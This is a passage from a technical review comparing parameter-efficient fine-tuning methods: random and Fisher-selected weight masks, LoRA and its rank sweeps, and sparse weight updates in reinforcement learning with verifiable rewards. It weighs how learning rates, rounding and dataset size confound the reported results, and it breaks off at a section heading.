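According to Xu and Zhang, Su and colleagues showed in 2023 that design differences between parameter-efficient methods can matter less in larger models. The OPT results fit this finding. Besides LoRA and BitFit, Xu and Zhang tested adapters (small trainable layers inserted into the network), prefix tuning (trainable vectors placed in front of the input) and AdaLoRA, which divides LoRA's rank unevenly between the matrices. The best and worst of these five methods were 2.1 points apart on OPT-125m, 0.9 on OPT-1.3b and 0.8 on OPT-13b.

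But these methods also train more parameters in a larger model. BitFit, for example, trains about 83,000 in OPT-125m and about 1.8 million in OPT-13b. The differences between designs may therefore shrink because the model is larger or because every design has enough parameters, and a comparison at default settings cannot separate the two explanations. The random-mask results support the second, because OPT-13b was no closer to full fine-tuning than the smaller models when the same number of parameters was trained.

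### Larger training sets need larger masks

The threshold rises when the training set is larger. Xu and Zhang repeated the experiment on two tasks with the full training sets, which have 67,300 examples for SST-2 and 27,300 for MultiRC, a task with questions about short passages. The table shows the results for OPT-1.3b on MultiRC.

| What is trained | 1,000 examples | 27,300 examples |
|---|---|---|
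| All weights | 67.6 | 81.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| Random mask, 0.1% | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Random mask, 0.001% | 59.0 | 72.2 |

With 1,000 examples, the 0.01% mask was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning. With the full training set, it was 6.7 points behind, although its score had risen. The mask's roughly 130,000 weights were therefore enough to fit the small training set but not the large one. Xu and Zhang also explain the gap by saying that larger datasets need more parameters.

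The 0.1% mask lost only 1.1 points with the full set, and it beat LoRA by 1.8 points with 1.3 million trainable parameters against LoRA's 1.6 million, so random placement was not the weakness. The number of examples does not fully explain the results either. On SST-2, which has more than twice as many examples as MultiRC, the 0.01% mask scored 95.4 and full fine-tuning 95.1. Classifying a sentence as positive or negative seems to need few weight changes however many examples there are.

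### Selected weights with separate learning-rate searches

Xu and Zhang compared random masks with other methods of fine-tuning but not with Fisher masks or difference pruning. Ploner and Akbik made that comparison on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. Their four tasks were classifying sentiment (SST-2), matching questions to answers (QNLI), finding names in text (CoNLL-2003) and sorting questions by type (TREC-6). They trained roughly 100,000 weights in each variant and repeated the training with five seeds.

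The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rule and task. They also trained the new classification layer first, with the pretrained model frozen, because this layer starts from random values and needs a lot of training. Otherwise, a subset that works best with a high learning rate could have scored higher or lower only because the layer was trained at that rate too.

| What is trained | Average score | Best learning rate on SST-2 |
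|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.9432 | 0.00001 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.9354 | 0.0005 |
| Large gradients on the task, small ones on pretraining text | 0.9314 | 0.0001 |
| Largest changes in a full run, trained again | 0.9313 | 0.004 |
| Random subset | 0.9299 | 0.007 |
| Largest gradients on the task | 0.9282 | 0.0001 |
| Bias terms (BitFit) | 0.9273 | 0.0007 |
| Largest gradients on pretraining text | 0.9260 | 0.0001 |
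| Largest changes in a full run, not trained again | 0.9259 | 0.0001 |

The random subset came third among the seven subsets, 0.15 percentage points behind the best selection rule. No selection rule beat it by a statistically significant margin; only full fine-tuning and LoRA did. Training only the weights that a complete fine-tuning run had changed most gained just 0.14 points over training a random subset, even though that choice uses about as much information as a rule can.

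The best rule divides a weight's Fisher score on the task by one plus its Fisher score on a sample of pretraining text, so it ranks weights higher if they matter for the task but less for general language. The subset it selected was significantly better than only two of the others, the last two in the table.

LoRA beat the masks partly because it trained more weights. At rank 4 it trains 0.12% of the weights, compared with about 0.08% for the bias terms. Ploner and Akbik also ran it at rank 2 (0.06%) and rank 3 (0.09%), where it averaged 0.931 and 0.933. So when LoRA trained about as many weights as the masks, it was at most 0.2 points ahead of the best mask.

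The best learning rate was higher for the random subset than for the largest-gradient subset. The gap was widest on SST-2, at 70-fold, and was 40-fold on QNLI, about 17-fold on CoNLL-2003 and 7-fold on TREC-6. When trained alone, the weights that had changed most in a full fine-tuning run needed almost the same high rates as random weights, while weights chosen by the gradient-based rules all needed much lower rates.

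Selection did help when the subsets were very small. Ploner and Akbik also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual model with 279 million weights, to find names in English text.

| Weights trained | Random | Largest gradients on the task | Task gradients discounted by pretraining gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 (0.01%) | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| 279,000 (0.1%) | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
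| 2.8 million (1%) | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| 28 million (10%) | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

With 28,000 weights, the two gradient rules scored almost three points higher than the random subset. With 279,000 or more, the differences were at most 0.4 points, and the random subset was ahead at two of the three sizes. This agrees with the OPT results, where random masks began to fall behind at roughly the same count.

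Part of the advantage at the smallest size may still come from the upper limit of the learning-rate search, as with the smallest random subsets of RoBERTa-base.

### Fisher masks that beat random ones

Other researchers have reported much larger advantages for Fisher masks. Xue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FISH-Tuning*, applied the rule to LoRA's matrices instead of the model's weights. They added a rank-16 LoRA to every layer of BERT, about 885,000 parameters in total, and trained only some of these parameters. They compared three ways of choosing them: those with the highest Fisher scores, a random selection, and those with the lowest scores (the reversed mask). The averages cover six GLUE tasks.

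| Share of LoRA parameters trained | Fisher, average | Random, average | Reversed, average | Fisher, SST-2 | Random, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.45 | 74.39 | 72.24 | 90.94 | 91.28 |
| 10% | 74.83 | 71.72 | 68.80 | 90.25 | 91.17 |
| 1% | 71.81 | 66.07 | 61.91 | 89.22 | 89.68 |
| 0.5% | 69.27 | 65.13 | 59.69 | 88.07 | 87.61 |

Training all of the LoRA parameters gave an average score of 75.61. The Fisher mask kept most of that with a tenth of the parameters, while the random mask lost almost four points. Sung, Nair and Raffel ran the original experiments with Fisher masks in 2021, on the model's own weights. According to Xue and colleagues, those experiments gave the same ranking, and the differences also shrank as the masks grew.

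Xue and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for any mask, including the random control. They used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for all masks on every classification task except one, where they used 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also used a single seed.

The random and reversed masks seem to have been undertrained. On MRPC, the random mask scored exactly 74.80 at both 1% and 0.5%, and the reversed mask got the same score at every share from 10% down. Identical scores from different masks usually mean that the models give the same answer to every question, which suggests that training had little effect.

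The most informative result is on SST-2, where the random mask beat the Fisher mask at every share from 50% down to 1%. SST-2 has about 18 times as many training examples as MRPC, so each pass through the data contains about 18 times as many steps, and a low learning rate does less harm. If the Fisher mask's advantage came from a better choice of weights, it should not disappear on the task with the most training.

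Xue and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With 1% of the LoRA parameters, training nearly converged after one epoch with the Fisher mask and after seven with the random mask, while the model trained with the reversed mask still solved no problems after ten. Xu and Zhang deliberately produced similarly slow learning by using small learning rates with sparse random masks, and scores kept rising as they trained for longer.

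The Fisher mask was still clearly ahead after ten epochs on GSM8K, and it might stay ahead of a random mask with a well-tuned learning rate. The experiment cannot settle this, because its results combine how good the selected parameters are with how quickly they respond to one particular learning rate. It does show that the Fisher rule works at the learning rates people normally use, which is a practical advantage because it saves them a search.

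In a smaller version of the test, Xue and colleagues compared Fisher and random masks at four sizes, using rank-1 LoRA on BERT's top five layers. The Fisher mask scored 2.6 points higher at one size, and the two differed by less than 0.8 points at the other three. At the largest size, the averages were 72.91 and 72.92.

### Gradient-based selection in vision

The strongest results for selected weights come from image classification. In *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a weight-selection rule called GPS with the image model ViT-B/16 on 24 classification tasks. GPS trained on average 0.36% of the weights and reached a mean accuracy of 78.64%. Full fine-tuning reached 70.36%, bias-only training 67.54% (with 0.20% of the weights) and LoRA 75.16% (with 0.90%).

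Unlike in the language experiments, full fine-tuning was well behind. Many of the 24 tasks have small training sets, and training all the weights on little data invites overfitting, so a method can gain several points just by training fewer weights. The comparison does not include a random mask of the same size, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right weights from the benefit of choosing few. LoRA does not select individual weights, yet its accuracy was almost five points above that of full fine-tuning, which suggests that a good part of the gain comes from restricting training.

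GPS selects the weights with the largest gradients among the inputs of each neuron, at least one per neuron, so that every part of the network can change. The researchers adopted this rule because the weights with the largest gradients in the whole network were mostly in the top layers, and they found that training these was not enough. A random mask spreads its weights over the network without such a rule. Selecting weights by gradient size alone can therefore leave large parts of the network frozen, a handicap that a random mask does not have.

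GPS also avoids a problem with Fisher scores on classification tasks, where the new classification layer starts from random values that distort the gradients reaching the pretrained weights. GPS computes its gradients from a loss that needs no classification layer and is lower when images of the same class have similar internal representations. Ploner and Akbik addressed the same problem by training the classification layer before computing their scores.

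### Random masks against LoRA on Gemma and Mistral

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) tested random masks on models newer than RoBERTa (2019) and OPT (2022). These were Gemma, with about 2 billion weights, and Mistral, with 7 billion, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The method, SpaRTA, draws the trainable weights from all layers, keeps the word embeddings frozen and trains the whole classification layer. The comparison included no selection rule, so it shows only whether scattered random weights can replace LoRA's structure.

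The table gives averages of the scores that Rios and colleagues report for seven GLUE tasks. The sparsest masks have a density of 0.037% on Gemma (about 800,000 weights) and 0.048% on Mistral (about 3.5 million). LoRA trained about 925,000 parameters on Gemma and 3.5 million on Mistral.

| Model | All weights | Random, 0.5% | Random, sparsest | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 84.4 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 83.2 |
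| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 85.1 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Mistral, base | 88.0 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

The sparsest random masks came within 0.7 points of LoRA on three of the four models but were 8.5 points behind on the base version of Gemma. The number of trainable weights alone cannot explain this gap, because the instruction-tuned Gemma did well with the same number of weights (800,000), which is several times what the OPT models needed.

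The failure again looks like undertraining. Base Gemma with the sparsest mask scored 57.8 on RTE and 70.3 on MRPC, while training only the classification layer gave 60.3 and 70.4. Training the 800,000 weights therefore gave no improvement on these tasks, which have the smallest training sets of the seven (about 2,200 and 3,700 examples). On SST-2, which has 66,000 examples, the mask scored 96.2 and LoRA 96.1.

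The settings make this explanation plausible. Rios and colleagues searched learning rates up to 10⁻³ and chose the best result within two epochs. For OPT-1.3b, Xu and Zhang had found that the best rate was 10⁻³ on nine of eleven tasks at 0.05%, a slightly higher density, and mostly 10⁻² at 0.01%. The best rate for Gemma may well have been above 10⁻³. The base models also had more to learn in the same two epochs, because they started with a random classification layer, while the instruction-tuned models took theirs from the pretrained vocabulary.

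Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of independent trainable parameters probably matters more than the structure of the update. To support this, they also subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and computed the rank of the differences. Almost all the matrices had full or nearly full rank, so ordinary fine-tuning does not produce the low-rank changes that LoRA imposes. But strict rank counts every direction, however small, so a full-rank change can still have nearly all of its size in a few directions. The comparison with LoRA is better evidence, because a low-rank update and a scattered one with about as many parameters reached similar scores on three of the four models.

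## Random weights in reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the model learns from its own answers, so a restricted model that learns slowly also produces poorer material to learn from. The success of random masks in the supervised experiments therefore did not guarantee that they would work in RLVR. Adewuyi and colleagues tested random masks in RLVR and concluded that a pretrained language model contains so many sparse sets of weights that suffice for RLVR that any large enough random draw will probably be one of them. They called this the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis.

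### The experiment

The three models come from the Qwen2.5 family and have 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights.

| Model | Training task | Test | Training steps | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Sorting names alphabetically | The same task | 150 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 100 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | GSM8K and MATH-500 | 100 | 8 |

MATH consists of competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K's grade-school problems. MATH-500 is a test set of 500 MATH problems. The sorting task has two turns, and the list of names grows in the second.

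The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt. The model generates a group of 8 or 16 answers, and the checker scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability more than 20% away from its value when the model generated the answer. Adewuyi and colleagues set the explicit KL penalty to zero.

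Each training step computed the gradient for the whole model and set it to zero outside the mask. This doesn't make computing gradients faster, but it saves memory because the optimizer keeps running averages only for the trainable weights. For the larger model at 0.1% density, these averages take up 24 megabytes.

Adewuyi and colleagues trained with twenty independent masks at 1% density, and nearly all of the masks matched or beat full fine-tuning. They used five masks at each lower density. The average score matched, exceeded or fell slightly short of full fine-tuning at densities down to 0.05%. It dropped sharply at 0.01%, and training collapsed at lower densities.

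Adewuyi and colleagues take the similar threshold across models and tasks as a sign that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable dimensions, whatever the task. The tested densities are too far apart to show what sets this minimum. The smaller models did well with 247,000 trainable weights and badly with 49,000, while the larger model did well with 770,000 and badly with 150,000. A minimum density between 0.01% and 0.05% would explain both results, but so would a minimum count between 150,000 and 247,000. In the supervised OPT experiments, count was a better predictor than density.

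RLVR also seems to need more trainable weights than those supervised tasks. OPT-1.3b matched full fine-tuning on the supervised tasks with about 130,000 trainable weights and 1,000 training examples, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell well short of full fine-tuning in RLVR with 150,000. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Learning rates

As in supervised fine-tuning, sparser masks needed higher learning rates. These are the rates that Adewuyi and colleagues used:

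| Density | Trainable weights, 0.5B | Learning rate, 0.5B | Trainable weights, 1.5B | Learning rate, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 million | 0.000001 | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.0001 | 15 million | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 million | 0.0001 | 7.7 million | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 0.001 | 1.5 million | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 0.001 | 770,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 0.001 | 150,000 | 0.004 |
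| 0.001% | 4,000 | 0.005 | 15,000 | 0.01 |

The optimizer explains the upper part of the table. The experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Every trainable weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small its gradient is. The gain from one step is about the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradients of all trainable weights. A random mask that leaves 1% of the weights trainable contains about 1% of this sum, so it needs a learning rate about 100 times higher to make the same progress. At 0.1%, it needs a rate 1,000 times higher. Both predictions agree with the table.

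Below 0.1% density, the best learning rates are lower than this rule predicts, by a factor of 2.5 to 10 at 0.01% and 10 to 20 at 0.001%. Adewuyi and colleagues took the best rate from a sweep, so higher rates probably made training unstable. If so, the collapse at very low densities happens partly because a few weights can't safely move far enough in 100 steps, and longer training might lower the threshold.

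The same reasoning explains why Fisher masks, which select the weights with the largest gradients, use lower learning rates. *Beyond the Lottery Ticket* (Adewuyi, 2025), a preliminary report on the sorting task, compared a mask of the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher scores on 1,024 samples with three random masks. The Fisher mask was trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the random masks at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. Both kinds came close to full fine-tuning, with no clear advantage for the Fisher mask. Adewuyi cancelled some runs in the learning-rate sweep when their scores did not rise early on, so the sweep gives little evidence about runs that improve late.

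### What the low overlap means

In the model with 490 million weights, two random 1% masks share only 0.01 × 0.01 of all the weights, or about 49,000. Adewuyi and colleagues report the overlap as a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in at least one of the masks:

49,000 / (4,900,000 + 4,900,000 − 49,000) = 0.005

The measured similarity between masks was 0.005 for both model sizes. At 0.01% density, two masks of 49,000 weights share only about five weights, so their similarity is about 0.00005.

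These overlap values follow from random sampling and would be the same for masks that failed to train. The finding is that nearly all the masks succeeded despite having so little in common. No three weights can all be indispensable, because only one 1% mask in a million would contain all three.

The result does not rule out that only a large subset of the weights is useful. If only a fifth of the weights, 98 million in this model, could contribute anything, each random 1% mask would still contain about 980,000 of them and might succeed through those alone. Random masks cannot reveal such a subset, because each contains about the same proportion of it.

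### How strong the evidence is

Every run used the same training seed, so the results show how much scores vary between masks but not between repeated runs of full fine-tuning. A single baseline run can score high or low by chance, which makes every mask look worse or better by comparison.

Adewuyi and colleagues also chose the learning rates by validation score and reported the same scores as results. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and picking the best of four equally good rates could add about that much through luck. This favours conditions with more rates to choose from and makes small advantages over full fine-tuning hard to interpret.

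The success rate is unclear too. Adewuyi and colleagues write that "nearly all" masks matched or beat full fine-tuning, but they also give a success rate of 20 out of 20. Both can be true if a few masks fell slightly short and still counted as successes, but they don't say how far short a mask could fall. With 19 successes out of 20, the lower limit on the share of good masks would drop from about 86% to about 78%. A smaller inconsistency is that their table gives GSM8K as the training set for the 0.5-billion-weight base model, while their text gives MATH.

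Mid-training breakdowns, which are common in reinforcement learning, happened much more often with masks than with full fine-tuning. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the large spread between masks at low densities to these breakdowns. A practitioner who uses a random mask to save memory may therefore need more restarts and a wider search for the learning rate, which would offset some of the benefit.

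The largest open question is whether these results hold at scale, since the models are small and 100 to 150 steps is a short training run. Adewuyi and colleagues expect larger models to be more redundant, which would make random masks work even better, but they also expect longer and more varied tasks to need more trainable weights. Because these effects are opposed, the 0.05% density may not carry over to a model 100 times larger. *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, by Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, still covers three models and two kinds of task in its ICML 2026 abstract, which reports that all the masks succeed. The 2026 measurements on larger models instead examine what happens to the weights when training may change all of them.

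### Which weights unrestricted training changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Only about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, across seven training algorithms and ten models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than 8,000 training steps, differed from its base model in 14% of its weights. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94% of the weights. After reinforcement learning, nearly all matrices had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers.

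If reinforcement learning needed the particular weights it changes, a random 1% mask would miss almost all of them. However, the share of weights counted as changed depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by at most 10⁻⁵, and many changes in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ raised the changed share from 4% to 28% in one model and from 19% to 48% in another, but left it at about 32% in DeepSeekMath.

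A fixed tolerance also treats large and small weights differently. A weight that doubles from one millionth to two millionths counts as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a relative tolerance small enough to detect any change in the stored value. It found that supervised fine-tuning changed 81% to 99% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed 8% to 64%, with the highest shares in models that had unusually long training.

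Both groups compared weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, the values it can represent are about 0.00006 apart. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, add each update to this copy, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model computes something. A small update can therefore change the 32-bit copy but leave the bfloat16 weight the same.

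*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. At every training step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, so Adam moved each weight by about that much per step. A weight of 0.01 has to move about 0.00004 before its rounded value is likely to change, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction.

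*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) covers a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion weights. It reports that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update in a GRPO run, and that the sparsity appeared when the program converted them to a less precise format. Zhu and colleagues came to a similar result by raising the learning rate, which removed most of the sparsity.

The model computes its answers with the rounded weights, so a change hidden by rounding has no effect until later steps add to it. A bfloat16 model with 80% of its weights unchanged therefore does solve the task with those weights at their pretrained values. But which weights change depends partly on the learning rate and the format's precision, so a weight that stays the same may still be usable for fine-tuning.

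Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights are enough on their own. They recorded which weights a full run had changed, returned to the starting model, and trained only those weights with the same data and settings. The average score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 on a set of reasoning tests in one experiment, and from 69.8 to 72.2 on MATH-500 in the other. They did not train a random set of the same size for comparison. Since random sets of 1% suffice in other RLVR runs, this result does not show that the changed weights are special.

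They trace the sparsity mainly to the training data, because text the model would already write requires little change to the weights. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 8% unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar to the model. A penalty on drift from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without). Some of these comparisons use public models that may also differ in other settings, such as the learning rate, so the data may not be the only cause.

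### Whether separate runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared which weights changed in pairs of runs. The table gives the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. Where the two runs changed different numbers of weights, the table gives this share for each run.

| What differed between the runs | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 61% | 37% |
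| Training data | 27% and 67% | 15% and 37% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59% and 33% | 23% and 13% |

The sets of weights that different runs change overlap well above chance. But even when two runs differ only in the seed, about 40% of the weights they change are changed by only one of them. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The shared changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns of the attention matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and persisted.

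Rounding probably accounts for part of this agreement. A large weight needs a larger change before its rounded value moves, and every run from the same starting model begins with the same large weights. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky studied, 95 to 98% of the weights were so large that a typical single step would not change their rounded values. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included more small weights than expected by chance.

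Zhu and colleagues argue that a second cause is at work and that RLVR avoids the weights that matter most to the pretrained model. They identify these principal weights in three steps:

1. Split a weight matrix into its singular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the matrix.
2. Rebuild the matrix from only the leading directions.
3. Mark the entries that are largest in the rebuilt matrix.

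RLVR changed fewer of these entries than chance would predict. The difference grew when the researchers left out principal weights that were themselves small.

Rounding could produce the same pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and small changes to large weights are rounded away. Leaving out the small weights removes the ones in which changes would show, so this test cannot distinguish avoidance from rounding. Zhu and colleagues also found that RLVR barely rotated the leading singular directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them a lot. But by their theorem, any small enough update leaves these directions nearly unchanged, regardless of the update's own direction.

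In their most direct test of the cause, they rotated the matrices in one layer and reordered its attention heads without changing the model's output. After training, the weights that had changed in this layer overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. This shows that the pretrained weights determine which positions change. It also limits what the identity of a single weight can mean, because two models can compute exactly the same function with different individual weights, and training then changes weights at different positions.

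### Why random masks can still succeed

Different learning rates explain much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of findings. When all weights are trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 needs about 40 steps in the same direction before its rounded value is likely to change. A random 1% mask is trained at 10⁻⁴, so a single step can be enough. Weights that stay the same in full training can therefore change, and contribute, in masked training. Even if some weights are more useful than others, a random 1% mask still contains hundreds of thousands of the more useful ones.

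Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of selected and random weights in RLVR. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths problems with several masks and averaged its scores on four tests: MATH-500, one set from the AMC competition and two from the harder AIME.

| Trainable weights | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
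| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| Smallest weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Smallest weights and all non-principal ones | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 57.0 |

The learning rate may explain why the last row seems to contradict the Multiple Ticket experiments. Freezing a random quarter of the weights lowered performance by 1.6 to 2.1 points, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues froze 99% with little or no loss. Zhu and colleagues list a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for their runs. At that rate, a random mask that trains 74% of the weights makes only about 74% of the progress per step, so it should lag behind. The gap shrank between 320 and 500 steps, as it would if the mask were only slower.

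The selected mask scored 0.9 points higher than the random mask of the same size after 320 steps and 1.4 points higher after 500. The gap at 500 steps comes entirely from the 2024 AIME test, which has only 30 problems. The two masks scored the same on the other three tests combined.

The comparison between principal and non-principal weights is stronger evidence that the choice of weights matters. Each mask holds half of the weights, and the non-principal half scored 1.6 points higher at both stages, although again mostly because of the 2024 AIME. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is also a handicap for large weights here. A separate learning-rate search for each half would show whether principal weights are worse to train or only slower to respond.

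Zhu and colleagues varied the learning rate in a related test comparing LoRA with a variant called PiSSA. Ordinary LoRA starts with one random matrix and one filled with zeros, while PiSSA starts both matrices from the principal directions of the pretrained weights. They tried three learning rates on two models, with ranks 8, 32 and 64 on the first and rank 64 on the second. PiSSA did no better than LoRA at any rate, and at the higher rates it often collapsed earlier. The choice of directions therefore affected how high a learning rate training could tolerate, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

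## How few trainable parameters suffice

In the two smaller models that Adewuyi and colleagues trained, random masks did badly with 49,000 trainable weights. Other ways of restricting training have their own minimum number of trainable parameters, sometimes far lower. An experiment can find each method's minimum by varying only its parameter count. LoRA suits this kind of experiment because its rank sets the parameter count.

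### Rank sweeps in supervised fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and also with all weights trainable. On Llama-3.1-8B, these ranks give from 3 million to about 1.4 billion trainable parameters. They tried a series of learning rates at every rank and compared the best results. Each run made one pass through Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. They measured log loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, which is less noisy than a test score.

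Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA had nearly the same learning curve. Lower ranks followed this curve at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. Thinking Machines attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity. The loss of low-rank runs kept falling, but more slowly, so the rank that suffices depends on the amount of data and on how much extra loss one accepts. On the 1-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA beat full fine-tuning on one dataset and lost on the other, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

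A fair sweep also depends on the multiplier α/r that LoRA applies to its update. The layer uses W₀ + (α/r)·BA, where r is the rank and α is a constant, 32 in these runs. BA is the sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A, and all of them have the same expected first update. Dividing by r averages these products, so the expected first change to the weights is the same at every rank. Accordingly, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. It was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

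Other multipliers behave differently. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) sets α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2. On a set of maths problems, the best learning rate for the Adam optimizer fell from 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 512, a factor of 14. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts a similar drop, by a factor of 16, because with a constant multiplier it expects the best rate to fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the rank. The same paper also reports this pattern in RLVR. With a constant multiplier, a sweep that uses one learning rate for all ranks would put either the low or the high ranks at a disadvantage.

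How much extra rank helps depends on the task. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) covers MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 100 classes.

| Rank | MNLI, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 72.4 | 0.114 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 0.106 |
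| 64 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 0.094 |
| 512 | 66.9 | 73.1 | 0.058 |

On MNLI, accuracy was still rising at rank 512, so no rank in the sweep was clearly enough. On CIFAR-100, rank 1 was nearly enough. Higher ranks halved the training loss but raised test accuracy by less than a point, so the extra parameters mostly helped fit the training images.

### Training sets that outgrow the adapter

According to Thinking Machines, LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has more parameters than there is information to learn. To check this, they estimate that memorizing a dataset takes at most about one bit per token and, based on experiments with synthetic data, that a network can store about two bits per parameter.

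Results from an older study with much larger training sets can be used to check this. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and swept the learning rate for each method. It used question-and-answer sets for code and maths, and also continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. The table gives the best scores in per cent, on HumanEval (short programs that must pass unit tests) for code and GSM8K for maths.

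| Training data | Tokens | LoRA, rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, questions and answers | 73 million | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, questions and answers | 103 million | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Python files | Up to 20 billion | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | Up to 20 billion | 20.3 | 29.3 |

On the question-and-answer sets, rank 256 matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining it fell well short, and on Python files it needed 20 billion tokens to perform about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. The capacity estimate predicts this gap. Rank 256 on all the matrices of Llama-2-7B gives about 640 million parameters, which could store roughly 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain up to 20 billion bits.

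The estimate works less well at lower ranks. Rank 16 has about 40 million parameters, which can store 80 million bits, enough for every token of the code set. Yet it scored only 35.8 after four passes, compared with 41.7 for rank 64. Being able to store the data therefore does not guarantee learning from it efficiently. Thinking Machines similarly notes that two bits per parameter is what a network can store after very long training.

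On the maths set, which is larger, rank 64 reached 62.4, nearly matching full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. On Tülu-v2-mix, a general mixture of instructions and conversations, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

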